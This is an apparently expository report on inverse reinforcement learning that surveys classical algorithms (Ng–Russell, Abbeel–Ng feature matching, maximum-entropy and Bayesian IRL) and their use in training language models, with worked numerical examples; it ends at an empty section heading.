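# Inverse reinforcement learning: inferring rewards from demonstrations and using them to train text and image generators

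## Background: rewards, policies and demonstrations

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a family of machine-learning methods that infer a reward function from examples of good behaviour. A reward function assigns a number to a state, an action or a finished output, with higher numbers being better. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an engineer supplies the reward function and an algorithm searches for behaviour that earns a high total reward. IRL instead starts with recordings of someone doing the task well and looks for a reward function that would explain what they did. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, posed the problem in 1998. Researchers first applied IRL to robotics, driving and modelling human behaviour, and now also use it to train language models and image generators.

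### States, actions and rewards

Reinforcement learning and IRL both describe a task as a Markov decision process. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) illustrates this with a self-driving car that has to merge into a lane of heavy traffic. At each moment the car is in some *state*, here the positions and speeds of the cars involved. Its *action* is to brake, accelerate or hold its speed. A *transition function* gives the probability of each possible next state, given the current state and the action. In traffic those probabilities depend on the road, the engine and the other drivers, so an engineer rarely knows them exactly. Training produces a *policy*, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state.

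The reward function scores what happens along the way. Arora and Doshi give a hand-written one for the merge: +1 for an action that reduces the difference in speed between the two cars near the junction, and −1 for an action that increases it. Rewards arrive at different times, and a *discount factor* γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much the later ones count. A reward t steps ahead has the weight γ to the power t. The value of a policy π from a starting state is then the total discounted reward it earns on average:

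$$V^{\pi}(s_0) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{t} R(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

An optimal policy is one whose value no other policy exceeds, whatever the starting state.

The hand-written reward for the merge covers only one part of good driving. A car could match the speed of the traffic and still pull in too close to the car behind it. The engineer can add a term for distance, but must then decide how much weight to give it relative to speed, and do the same for every further term. A mistake can lead to bad behaviour, because the algorithm optimises the rule as written. In a standard textbook example, a vacuum robot that earns reward each time it cleans up dirt does best by dumping the dirt out and cleaning it up again.

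### Text generation as a decision process

The same terms apply to a language model, which writes text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, give an example in which the starting state is the prompt "The color of the sky". The model's action is to choose a token from its vocabulary, such as "is", and the next state is the old text with that token added. If the next action is "blue", the state becomes "The color of the sky is blue". The process stops when the model chooses an end-of-text token or reaches a length limit. The language model is the policy because it assigns a probability to every possible next token, given the text so far.

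One thing is much easier here than on the road. The transition function is known and involves no chance, since adding a token to a text always gives the same longer text. A researcher can therefore generate as many complete answers as the computing budget allows, without a simulator and without risk to anyone. Each state also contains its whole history, so the probability of an entire answer is simply the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

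$$\pi(a_1,\dots,a_H \mid x) = \prod_{h=1}^{H} \pi(a_h \mid x, a_1,\dots,a_{h-1})$$

Here x is the prompt and H is the number of tokens. Using this identity, researchers can switch between treating each of the model's tokens as an action and treating its whole answer as a single action with one reward at the end.

In text generation, the discount factor γ determines how much less a final reward is worth as the answer gets longer. Sun and van der Schaar point out that with γ = 1, a correct answer of 300,000 tokens is worth as much as one of 300. With γ = 0.999, a reward of 1 at the end of an answer is worth about 0.74 at the start if the answer is 300 tokens long and about 0.05 if it is 3,000, so training would favour shorter answers.

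Text generation lacks a reward. A game has a score, and a robot arm has either picked up the cup or dropped it, but nothing in the process of adding tokens to a text measures whether the result is helpful, accurate or well written. Sun and van der Schaar therefore describe text generation as a decision process without a reward function.

### The forward problem and the inverse problem

The forward problem is to find a policy with high value, given the states, actions, transitions and reward. The inverse problem starts with a set of *demonstrations*, which are recorded examples of the behaviour to learn, such as the logged path of a skilled driver or a prompt with a good answer. The goal is to find a reward function under which the demonstrated behaviour is optimal, or at least probable.

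Russell argued for studying the inverse problem partly because people weigh several considerations at once, and an observer may be able to list them (speed, cost, comfort) without knowing the weights. Abbeel and Ng (2004) made this point about driving in *Apprenticeship Learning by Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. It may be difficult to write down how a driver should trade one aim off against another, but an expert can easily demonstrate it. Similarly, an experienced doctor can write a good answer to a frightened patient's question but would struggle to produce a formula that scores such answers.

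According to Arora and Doshi, Russell also argued that a reward transfers to new situations better than a policy does. For example, a table that maps driving situations to pedal movements may be useless in a car whose brakes behave differently, but a reward for keeping a safe distance still applies, and a learner can use it to work out new pedal movements. In the best-known early success, researchers inferred an expert helicopter pilot's preferences over 24 features of flight from recorded data, then ran ordinary reinforcement learning on the inferred reward to teach a remote-controlled helicopter advanced manoeuvres. Others used an inferred reward only to predict behaviour, such as the routes that taxi drivers would take.

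Demonstrations alone never determine the reward, so algorithms must choose one, and they differ in how they do so. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use the term degeneracy when many reward functions make the same policy optimal. These include a reward of zero everywhere, under which all policies do equally well.

### Copying the demonstrations directly

The obvious alternative to inferring a reward from good demonstrations is to train the policy to reproduce them, which roboticists call *behaviour cloning*. For each state in the recordings, the trainer adjusts the model to make the expert's action more probable. The equivalent for language models is *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT), which raises the probability of demonstrated answers token by token, without using a reward. According to *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*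 (2024), this kind of imitation dominates both the pretraining of language models on large text collections and their later fine-tuning, largely because it is simple and scales well.

The classic objection to cloning is that errors compound. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) explain this with a bound in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. Suppose a cloned policy errs with probability ε in the states that the expert visits. A mistake can carry it into a state that the expert never visited, where the training data gives it no guidance and it may err at every remaining step. A task of T steps has T chances for a first mistake, each followed by up to T steps of further mistakes, so the expected number of mistakes can reach T²ε. If mistakes did not affect later states, it would be about Tε. For an error rate of one in a thousand and a task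 of 100 steps, these figures are 10 and 0.1. In some problems the growth is in fact quadratic, so a better proof could not remove it in general.

Ross and colleagues proposed an algorithm called DAgger as a remedy. The learner acts, the expert says what they would have done in the states the learner reached, and the algorithm adds those answers to the training data. If an expert can recover from a wrong action with few further mistakes, the learner's number of mistakes then grows in proportion to T. However, DAgger requires an expert to be available throughout training.

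More recent theory has narrowed the objection considerably. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) studied cloning with the logarithmic loss, the loss SFT uses. They found that the number of demonstrations needed does not grow with the length of the task, provided that the learner's class of policies contains the expert's policy, the range of the total reward stays fixed as the task gets longer, and one set of parameters serves all time steps. Their experiments on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game agreed with this, and their experiments on language generation agreed broadly, though less cleanly.

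In *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) dropped the assumption about the expert's policy and found that errors can again grow with length, even when the class contains a model close to the expert. They also proved that no objective that sums a loss over single tokens avoids this growth in the worst case. One of their examples of a mismatch between model and expert is a small model that learns from the outputs of a more powerful one. Compounding error is therefore a risk of SFT when the model cannot represent its demonstrator, but otherwise it is a weak general argument against SFT. These are worst-case results, so how much errors compound in a given language model has to be measured.

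### Rewards from comparisons and from automatic checks

IRL is one of several ways to fill the gap where the reward should be. The most familiar in language modelling is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which annotators compare two answers to the same prompt and pick the better. Annotators usually find it easier to choose between two answers than to write a good one, which makes such data cheaper to collect. The trainer then fits a reward model r to the choices, commonly with the Bradley–Terry formula, which sets the probability that an annotator prefers answer y⁺ to answer y⁻ at

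$$P(y^{+} \succ y^{-} \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y^{+}) - r(x,y^{-}))}}$$

A lead of one point in reward corresponds to a 73% chance of winning the comparison.

A comparison includes both a better answer and a worse one, while a demonstration comes without a worse answer. An IRL method therefore has to contrast the demonstration with something else, often the outputs of the model being trained.

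A *verifiable reward* needs neither kind of data. An automatic check computes it, for example by running a program's unit tests or comparing a sum with the known answer. Sun and van der Schaar cite DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, as evidence of how much rule-based rewards can improve mathematical reasoning. Training on such a reward is the ordinary forward problem, since a person wrote the rule. Verifiable rewards are available only where someone can write such a rule, which excludes most of what people ask a chat assistant to do.

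The term "inverse reinforcement learning" (IRL) has a broad and a narrow sense. Sun and van der Schaar use it broadly to include RLHF and direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on comparisons without first fitting a reward model. They include both because both infer an underlying objective from human feedback, although their overview of problem settings lists preference-based learning separately from IRL. In the older, narrower sense, used in Gleave and Toyer's *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), IRL infers a reward that explains an expert's demonstrations. *Inverse-RLignment* (2024) uses the term in this sense for language models. The rest of this report also uses the narrow sense.

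### Training a generator on a reward

Whatever its origin, a reward has to change the model, and most methods for text start from an SFT model and limit how far training can move away from it. They keep a frozen copy, the *reference policy*, and subtract a penalty based on the *KL divergence*, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

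The KL divergence here is the average, over the policy's own answers, of the logarithm of π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x). It is zero when the two models agree. The coefficient β sets the price of departure, and the best policy under this objective has a simple form:

$$\pi^{*}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The optimal policy π* reweights the reference policy's answers according to their reward. With β = 0.1, a reward that is higher by 0.1 raises an answer's odds against another by a factor of about 2.7. An answer with zero probability under the reference policy still has zero probability under π*, however high its reward. The reward can also be recovered from the two policies, since β log(π*/π_ref) equals the reward up to a constant for each prompt. DPO uses this to do without a separate reward model.

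*Policy-gradient* methods search for this policy by trial and error. The trainer samples answers from the current model (*on-policy samples*), scores them with the reward, and raises or lowers the probability of each answer according to its *advantage*, which is its score minus a baseline. SFT, by contrast, only raises the probability of text that the model didn't generate. Older policy-gradient methods such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO) train a second network, the critic, to predict the baseline.

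Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) traces to DeepSeek's work on mathematics, removes the critic. It samples a group of answers to one prompt and computes each answer's advantage by subtracting the group's mean reward from the answer's reward, then dividing the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If all the answers earn the same reward, as when a pass-or-fail check rejects every one, all the advantages are zero. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) notes that only the KL penalty then updates the model.

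## Fitting a reward to expert behaviour

Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* begins with the easiest version of the inverse problem, in which the task has a finite list of states and the learner knows all the transition probabilities and the expert's action in every state. Later methods drop these assumptions one by one, and the formula researchers now use for text and image generators slightly extends one of those methods.

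### Ng and Russell's linear program

We label the actions so that the expert's choice in each state is a₁. P_a is the matrix whose row for state s lists the probabilities of each next state after action a, and R is the vector of rewards, one for each state. The value of a state under the expert's policy is its reward plus the expected value of the next state, discounted by a factor γ. The vector of these values, V, therefore satisfies V = R + γP_{a₁}V. Solving for V gives V = (I − γP_{a₁})⁻¹R, where I is the identity matrix.

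A policy is optimal exactly when no single deviation pays, meaning that the expert could not gain in any state by taking another action once and then returning to the policy. Songhwai Oh, in the lecture slides *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, shows how this simplifies. The reward depends only on the current state, so the expert collects it whichever action comes next, and it cancels from the comparison. Only the value of the next state matters, which gives P_{a₁}V ≥ P_aV. Substituting the expression for V produces Ng and Russell's condition:

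$$(P_{a_1} - P_a)(I - \gamma P_{a_1})^{-1} R \succeq 0 \quad \text{for every other action } a$$

The symbol ⪰ means that every entry of the vector on the left is at least zero.

Suppose there are only two places, A and B, and the expert can choose where to be at each step and always chooses B. The condition then reduces to R(B) ≥ R(A). Rewards of 0 for A and 1 for B satisfy it, but so do −3 and −2.9. The all-zero reward satisfies the general condition in every problem, because any matrix times a zero vector is a zero vector and the condition allows equality. Some other changes to a reward, such as reward shaping, also leave the optimal policy unchanged.

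Ng and Russell chose among the rewards that pass by adding two preferences. They wanted the expert's action to beat the next-best action by as much as possible, and they wanted the rewards to be small. Written out, with P_a(s) for the row of P_a that belongs to state s, the problem is

$$\max_{R}\; \sum_{s} \min_{a \neq a_1} \Big[\big(P_{a_1}(s) - P_a(s)\big)(I - \gamma P_{a_1})^{-1} R\Big] \;-\; \lambda \sum_s |R(s)|$$

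subject to the condition above and to a limit R_max on the size of each reward. Without the limit, doubling all the rewards would double the margin, and the problem would have no solution. The penalty λ favours rewards that are zero in most states. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* (2018) reproduces one of Ng and Russell's examples, in which a single state carries all the reward, and shows the estimate becoming simpler as λ rises. Everything here is linear or piecewise linear in R, so standard linear-programming software can solve it efficiently.

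In the two-place example, with R_max = 1, the bracket equals R(B) − R(A) in both states. If λ is below 2, the best rewards are −1 for A and 1 for B. If λ is above 2, the penalty outweighs the margin and the best rewards are both 0, the useless answer the margin term is meant to exclude. Someone has to choose λ without guidance from the demonstrations.

With infinitely many states, nobody can write down every constraint, so the learner approximates by checking a sample of states and assuming that the reward is a weighted sum of features. There may be no such sum that makes the expert exactly optimal, so lecture slides from Brown University (2024) suggest penalising violations of the constraints instead of forbidding them. Ng and Russell also gave an algorithm for learning from recorded trajectories alone, which the same slides describe as impractical but an important first step.

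A more basic weakness of the linear program is that it selects a reward by two rules of thumb, with no guarantee that a policy trained on that reward will do well by the expert's actual standard.

### Matching the expert's features

Abbeel and Ng sought a policy that does about as well as the expert under the expert's own, unknown reward, rather than trying to recover that reward. Their one large assumption is that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, R*(s) = w*·φ(s). The feature map φ describes a state by k numbers between 0 and 1. In driving, for example, these can indicate whether the car is in the right lane or has just hit another car. The absolute values of the weights w* add up to at most 1.

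They then define the *feature expectations* of a policy, the discounted total of each feature that the policy accumulates on average:

$$\mu(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{t} \phi(s_t)\right]$$

Since the reward is a weighted sum of features, the value of a policy is the same weighted sum of its feature expectations, w*·μ(π). Two policies with equal feature expectations have equal value whatever the weights are, so the learner can match the expert's value by matching its feature expectations, without learning w*.

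An approximate match is nearly as good. If the learner's policy π̃ has feature expectations within a distance ε of the expert's, μ_E, then

$$|w^{*}\!\cdot\mu(\tilde\pi) - w^{*}\!\cdot\mu_E| \;\le\; \|w^{*}\|_2\,\|\mu(\tilde\pi)-\mu_E\|_2 \;\le\; \varepsilon$$

The first inequality is Cauchy–Schwarz, which bounds the inner product of two vectors by the product of their lengths. The second holds because w* has length at most 1.

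To find such a policy, the algorithm starts from an arbitrary one and repeats a loop:

1. Find the weights w, of length at most 1, under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the largest margin t.
2. If t is at most ε, stop.
3. Otherwise run ordinary reinforcement learning on the reward w·φ, add the resulting policy to the collection and return to step 1.

Each policy is a point in k-dimensional space, and step 1 looks for the direction that best separates the expert's point from all the others. A support vector machine, a standard classifier, uses the same calculation to separate two groups of data. Step 3 then produces the policy that goes as far as possible in that direction, where the earlier policies fell short.

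When the loop stops, no choice of weights makes the expert beat every policy in the collection by more than ε. At least one policy is therefore within ε of the expert under w*, but the algorithm can't tell which. A designer can inspect the policies and pick one. Alternatively, the learner can pick a policy at random at the start of each run, with probabilities that bring the average features close to the expert's. This mixture keeps the guarantee, but it can behave nothing like the expert. If the only feature were the car's distance from the left kerb, choosing the left or right lane by coin toss would match the average distance of an expert who always drives in the middle.

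Abbeel and Ng also bounded the number of demonstrations needed. To come within ε of the expert with probability 1 − δ, it is enough to have

$$m \ge \frac{2k}{(\varepsilon(1-\gamma))^2}\,\log\frac{2k}{\delta}$$

With 15 features, a tolerance of a tenth of the largest possible total reward and 95% confidence, this comes to about 19,000 trajectories. If the features can't express the true reward exactly, the extra loss is at most proportional to the largest error in any state.

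The experiments needed far less data than the bound requires. In a simulator, one author drove a car for two minutes in each of five styles, on a motorway where it was faster than all the other cars. Fifteen features recorded which lane or verge the car was in and its distance to the nearest car in that lane. For each style, the algorithm ran for 30 rounds and the researchers chose one of the resulting policies by inspection. The figures below cover three styles. In "nice", the driver avoids collisions and prefers the right lane. In "right lane nasty", the driver uses the right verge and comes back onto the road to hit cars. In "middle lane", the driver stays in the middle and ignores other cars.

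| Style | | Collision | Middle lane | Right lane | Right verge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nice | Expert | 0.0000 | 0.2033 | 0.5983 | 0.0658 |
| | Learned policy | 0.0001 | 0.2287 | 0.6041 | 0.0764 |
| | Weight | −0.0767 | 0.0078 | 0.0318 | −0.0035 |
| Right lane nasty | Expert | 0.0600 | 0.0033 | 0.2908 | 0.7058 |
| | Learned policy | 0.0569 | 0.0000 | 0.2666 | 0.7334 |
| | Weight | 0.1079 | −0.0666 | 0.0590 | 0.0564 |
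| Middle lane | Expert | 0.0600 | 1.0000 | 0.0000 | 0.0000 |
| | Learned policy | 0.0542 | 1.0000 | 0.0000 | 0.0000 |
| | Weight | 0.0094 | 0.8126 | −0.5099 | −0.0154 |

The learned policies came close to the demonstrated features in all three cases. The nasty driver and the middle-lane driver crashed equally often, yet the weight on collisions is large for the nasty driver and close to zero for the other. The nasty driver left the verge to crash, while the middle-lane driver would have behaved the same way on an empty road. A reward fitted to the whole pattern of driving can therefore distinguish two drivers with the same collision count. This evidence is only suggestive, because Abbeel and Ng prove nothing about the weights. The experiment also had no true reward against which to score the policies.

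In a second experiment, Abbeel and Ng built grids of 128 by 128 cells, divided them into 64 square regions and gave a few regions a positive reward. Moves failed 30% of the time. The researchers compared their algorithm with direct copying, including a learner that repeated the expert's action in any state it had seen and acted at random elsewhere. The IRL algorithm approached the expert's performance with far fewer demonstrations. It had to estimate only 64 weights, while the copying learner needed an example for each of more than 16,000 cells. It could also plan with an exact model of the grid, which the copying learner lacked.

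### Maximum-entropy IRL

In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) objected that feature matching doesn't determine which policy to use. Many policies, and many mixtures of policies, produce the same feature totals, and Abbeel and Ng gave no principle for choosing among them. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues were also concerned about imperfect experts. Suppose a driver takes the motorway to the airport on eight trips out of ten and local roads on the other two. An optimal driver never takes the worse route, so a learner that assumes optimality has to conclude that both routes are equally good, even though the driver clearly prefers the motorway.

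Ziebart and colleagues assigned probabilities to whole paths. They chose the distribution with the highest entropy, or most even spread, among those whose average features match the expert's. It makes one path more likely than another only as far as the features require. Gleave and Toyer mention a formal argument for this. If an adversary may pick the true distribution from all those that fit the data, the maximum-entropy distribution gives the lowest expected log loss, a standard penalty for assigning low probability to what happens.

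Maximising entropy under these constraints is a textbook problem with one multiplier for each feature. Setting the derivative to zero shows that the logarithm of a path's probability must equal a weighted sum of its features plus a constant. For a path ζ with feature totals f_ζ, this gives

$$P(\zeta \mid \theta) = \frac{e^{\theta \cdot f_\zeta}}{Z(\theta)}, \qquad Z(\theta) = \sum_{\zeta'} e^{\theta \cdot f_{\zeta'}}$$

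The multipliers θ act as reward weights, and θ·f_ζ is the path's total reward. Paths with equal rewards have equal probability, and one extra point of reward makes a path e ≈ 2.7 times as probable. Mistakes are improbable but still possible, so a demonstration that includes a few of them no longer contradicts the model.

The weights that satisfy the constraints are also the ones that make the demonstrations most probable, so the learner can find them by gradient ascent on the log-likelihood. For an average demonstration with features f̃, the log-likelihood is θ·f̃ − log Z(θ). The derivative of log Z(θ) is the average of the features under the model's own distribution, so

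$$\nabla_\theta L = \tilde f - \sum_{\zeta} P(\zeta \mid \theta)\, f_\zeta$$

The gradient is the expert's features minus the learner's features, so if the expert's paths contain more motorway than the learner's, the weight on motorways goes up.

For the airport driver, we can use one feature, equal to 1 for the motorway and 0 for local roads, and start with θ = 0. The model then gives each route a probability of 0.5, while the driver's feature average is 0.8, so the gradient is 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3. A step of size 1 moves θ to 0.3, which raises the model's probability of the motorway to 0.57 and leaves a gradient of 0.23. The steps shrink as θ approaches log(0.8/0.2) ≈ 1.39, where the model's probability of the motorway is 0.8 and θ captures the preference that was lost under the assumption of strict optimality.

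### The cost of the normalising sum

Z(θ) is hard to compute because it sums a term for every possible path. The number of paths grows exponentially with their length, so listing them all is impractical even for a modest road map. The sum also changes with θ, so the learner has to deal with it again at every gradient step.

Ziebart and colleagues avoided listing every path by exploiting the junctions that many paths share. A backward pass starts at the destination and computes, for each road segment, the combined weight of all the ways to continue from there. Dividing the weight of one turn by the total weight of all available turns gives the probability of that turn. A forward pass from the starting point then uses these probabilities to compute how often the model visits each segment, which is enough to calculate the gradient. The amount of computation grows with the size of the map times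 the length of the trip.

This shortcut doesn't work for text, because each state is the whole text so far and two different beginnings never lead to the same state. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible texts of 100 tokens. Methods for large problems, such as guided cost learning, therefore estimate the sum from samples.

### Predicting taxi routes

Ziebart and colleagues tested the method on the road network around Pittsburgh, with more than 300,000 road segments as states and 900,000 possible transitions as actions. They collected GPS traces from 25 taxi drivers over 12 weeks, covering more than 100,000 miles. They discarded trips that were too short, circular or noisy, then trained on 20% of the rest and tested on the other 7,403. The reward had 22 features, which counted miles on each type of road and turns of each kind, and it used the same weights for all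 drivers and destinations.

Each model had to predict the route of a trip from only its start and end. The comparison included a simple rule that picks the fastest route, a maximum-margin method, and an "action" model, which chooses each turn with a probability that depends on the best possible route for the rest of the trip. The table also gives the result of using the action model's learned weights to find the single best route.

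| Model | Distance shared with the real route | Trips with at least 90% shared | Average log-probability of real routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.38% | 43.12% | – |
| Maximum margin | 75.29% | 46.56% | – |
| Action model | 77.30% | 50.37% | −7.91 |
| Action model, cheapest route | 77.74% | 50.75% | – |
| Maximum entropy | 78.79% | 52.98% | −6.85 |

Maximum entropy came first on every measure, and the differences were statistically significant. It beat the best alternative by only about one percentage point of distance in predicting the single most likely route, but it did much better at assigning probabilities. Its average log-probability for the real routes was 1.06 higher than the action model's, so it gave them nearly three times as much probability, as a geometric average.

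One reason for the gap is that the action model divides probability turn by turn. Suppose three equally good paths lead from A to B, and two of them share their first road. The action model splits probability evenly at the first turn, so the path with its own first road gets 50% and the other two get 25% each. The maximum-entropy model compares complete paths and gives each a third. The action model's probabilities can also differ for the return journey over the same roads.

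To speed up training, Ziebart and colleagues limited the model to a fixed set of reasonably good paths, so the test doesn't show how it would perform with every possible route.

### Random outcomes and causal entropy

The path formula is exact only when each action has a single possible outcome. For other problems, Ziebart and colleagues multiplied e^{reward} by the probability of the transitions along the path, an approximation they proposed for cases where chance has little effect on behaviour. Gleave and Toyer explain that when chance matters, a path with a very high reward can receive a high probability even if it depends on unlikely luck, so the model predicts that people will gamble.

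Suppose a safe action always earns 1, while a risky action earns 5 with probability 0.1 and −5 with probability 0.9. The risky action loses 4 on average. The approximate formula gives the safe path a weight of e¹ ≈ 2.7 and the lucky path a weight of 0.1 × e⁵ ≈ 14.8, so it predicts that a person would take the risky action about 85% of the time.

The cause is the kind of entropy being maximised. The entropy of a whole path is the sum of two parts, the uncertainty in the person's choices and the uncertainty in how the world responds. Maximising the total rewards a policy for choosing actions with unpredictable results. *Maximum causal entropy* IRL, which Ziebart also introduced, maximises only the uncertainty in the choices, given what the person knows at the time. The solution replaces the path formula with a recursion that Gleave and Toyer call soft value iteration:

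$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[V(s')\big], \qquad V(s) = \log \sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}, \qquad \pi(a \mid s) = e^{Q(s,a) - V(s)}$$

Q(s,a) is the value of taking action a in state s, and s′ is the next state. Ordinary planning sets V(s) to the largest Q value, whereas this recursion uses a smoothed maximum. It averages over the possible next states before taking the exponential, so lucky outcomes no longer inflate an action's weight. In the example, Q is 1 for the safe action and −4 for the risky one, and the probability of choosing the risky action drops to 0.7%.

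The gradient is still the expert's features minus the learner's. Gleave and Toyer show that a neural network can replace the weighted sum of features, in which case the gradient of the network's output replaces the features. The maximum-entropy justification then no longer applies, but they report that the method still seems to work well in practice. When each action has only one possible outcome, the state-transition part of the entropy is zero and the two versions agree. This is true of adding a token to a text, so the simple path formula is correct for language models.

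### Bayesian IRL

All these methods return a single reward, even when the evidence supports several. Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), instead computed a probability distribution over rewards. They start from a prior and assume that the expert picks action a in state s with probability proportional to e^{αQ*(s,a)}, where Q* is the value of taking that action and behaving optimally afterwards, and α expresses confidence in the expert's skill. Bayes' theorem then gives the posterior probability of each reward. Under a prior that favours rewards near zero (a Laplace distribution), and with a complete record of an optimal expert, the most probable reward is the one that Ng and Russell's algorithm returns. But the most probable reward may be a poor summary of the distribution, which often has several peaks. Ramachandran and Amir proved that a learner who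 wants to lose as little value as possible on average should act optimally for the *mean* reward. On random problems with 10 to 1,000 states and imperfect simulated experts, their estimates were closer to the true rewards than those of Ng and Russell's algorithm, and the resulting policies lost less value. The basic method is slow because it has to solve a full planning problem for each reward it tries, possibly thousands of times, as *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out. Researchers have instead scaled up maximum-entropy methods.

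### Adding a reference policy

For a generator, a path is a complete answer y to a prompt x, and the maximum-entropy formula makes its probability proportional to e^{r(x,y)}. If all rewards are equal, every string of tokens is equally probable, and almost all strings are gibberish. The reward would therefore have to encode spelling, grammar and sense before it could rank good answers. A pretrained model already encodes most of this, so it makes sense to measure departures from that model instead of from a uniform distribution.

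The objective with a KL penalty does this. Its solution, which the background section stated without proof, takes only a few lines to derive. Leaving out the prompt, the objective is

$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\, r(y) - \beta \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}$$

Define a candidate policy by reweighting the reference and dividing by a constant Z so that the probabilities add up to 1:

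$$\pi^{*}(y) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

Taking logarithms gives r(y) = β log(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β log Z. Putting this into the objective cancels the reference policy and leaves

$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^{*})$$

The first term doesn't depend on π. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so π = π* is the unique best policy. Maximum-entropy IRL is the special case in which β is 1 and the reference policy gives all answers the same probability, because the KL penalty is then a constant minus the entropy.

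The inverse problem uses the same equation to get the reward from the two policies. With the expert's policy π_E in place of π*, the reward is β log(π_E(y)/π_ref(y)) plus a constant. Take a prompt with only three possible answers and set β = 1:

| Answer | Reference policy | Expert | Expert ÷ reference | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.33 | −1.10 |
| Second | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1 | 0 |
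| Third | 0.1 | 0.5 | 5 | 1.61 |

Multiplying each reference probability by e^{reward} gives 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, which is the expert's distribution. Adding 2 to all three rewards would multiply each product by e^2, and dividing by Z would cancel that factor, so the rewards are determined only up to an additive constant. With β = 0.5, rewards half as large would explain the same behaviour.

These rewards measure how the expert differs from the reference policy, not how good the answers are. The second answer has a reward of zero because the expert and the reference policy give it equally often. If the reference policy already matched the expert, every reward would be equal, however good or bad the answers were. The KL penalty also has to stay during training. A policy that maximised these rewards without it would give the third answer every time, while the expert gives it only half the time.

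The learner can reach the same rewards, up to a constant, with the maximum-entropy gradient. Each answer has its own reward, and all three start at zero, so the policy equals the reference. The expert's probabilities minus the policy's are −0.4, 0 and 0.4, and a step of size 1 makes these the new rewards. The policy's probabilities become about 0.47, 0.35 and 0.18, which are closer to the expert's. With repeated steps, the rewards settle at −1.27, −0.17 and 1.44, which are the rewards in the table shifted down by 0.17.

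Real prompts have too many possible answers for each to have its own reward, so the reward has to depend on features that answers share. Suppose the only feature is whether an answer includes a source, and only the third answer does. The expert includes a source half the time, and a reward of log 9 ≈ 2.20 for including one makes the policy do the same, with probabilities of 0.33, 0.17 and 0.5 for the three answers. The first answer is still twice as likely as the second, as it is under the reference policy, although the expert prefers the second. When the features don't distinguish two answers, the ratio of their probabilities stays the same as under the reference policy.

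Shared features also make it possible to learn from few examples. A typical dataset has one expert answer per prompt rather than the expert's probability for every possible answer. If the reward could take any value for any answer, the best fit would raise the demonstrated answer's reward without limit relative to all the others, and the policy would just repeat the demonstrations. Making the reward depend on features common to many prompts prevents this and also lets it score answers that no expert has written.

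## Why behaviour does not determine a single reward

Someone's reward is hard to infer from their behaviour for two separate reasons. Many different rewards lead to the same policy, so the reward would be ambiguous even if the observer knew the expert's policy exactly. Real experts also make mistakes, so the observer has to decide which actions show what the expert wanted and which were errors. Watching the expert in new situations can remove much of the ambiguity between rewards, but the observer cannot separate goals from errors just by watching more.

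### Reward shaping

A robot that earns a reward only when it reaches a door may wander for a long time before its first success, so designers often add a bonus for progress. The bonus can backfire. If the robot earns 1 for each step towards the door and loses nothing for a step away, it may do best by stepping back and forth for ever. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) found a form of bonus that avoids this, which they set out in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. The designer chooses a *potential* Φ, which is any function that gives each state a number, and pays the robot for changes in it:

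$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

If Φ is minus the distance to the door, a step towards the door earns a bonus and a step away costs something. Over a whole path, the bonuses cancel:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{t}\big[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big] = -\Phi(s_0)$$

The robot gains γΦ(s₁) on its first step and loses the same amount on its second. Later terms cancel in the same way, leaving only the starting state's potential, which doesn't depend on what the robot does. Shaping therefore changes the value of every policy by the same amount and doesn't change their ranking. Ng and colleagues also proved that, unless the designer knows more about the environment, any change to a reward other than shaping or multiplying all rewards by a positive number may make a worse policy optimal.

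This freedom is useful for training a robot, but it also means that nobody can use recorded behaviour to distinguish a reward from its shaped versions.

### What an exactly known policy reveals

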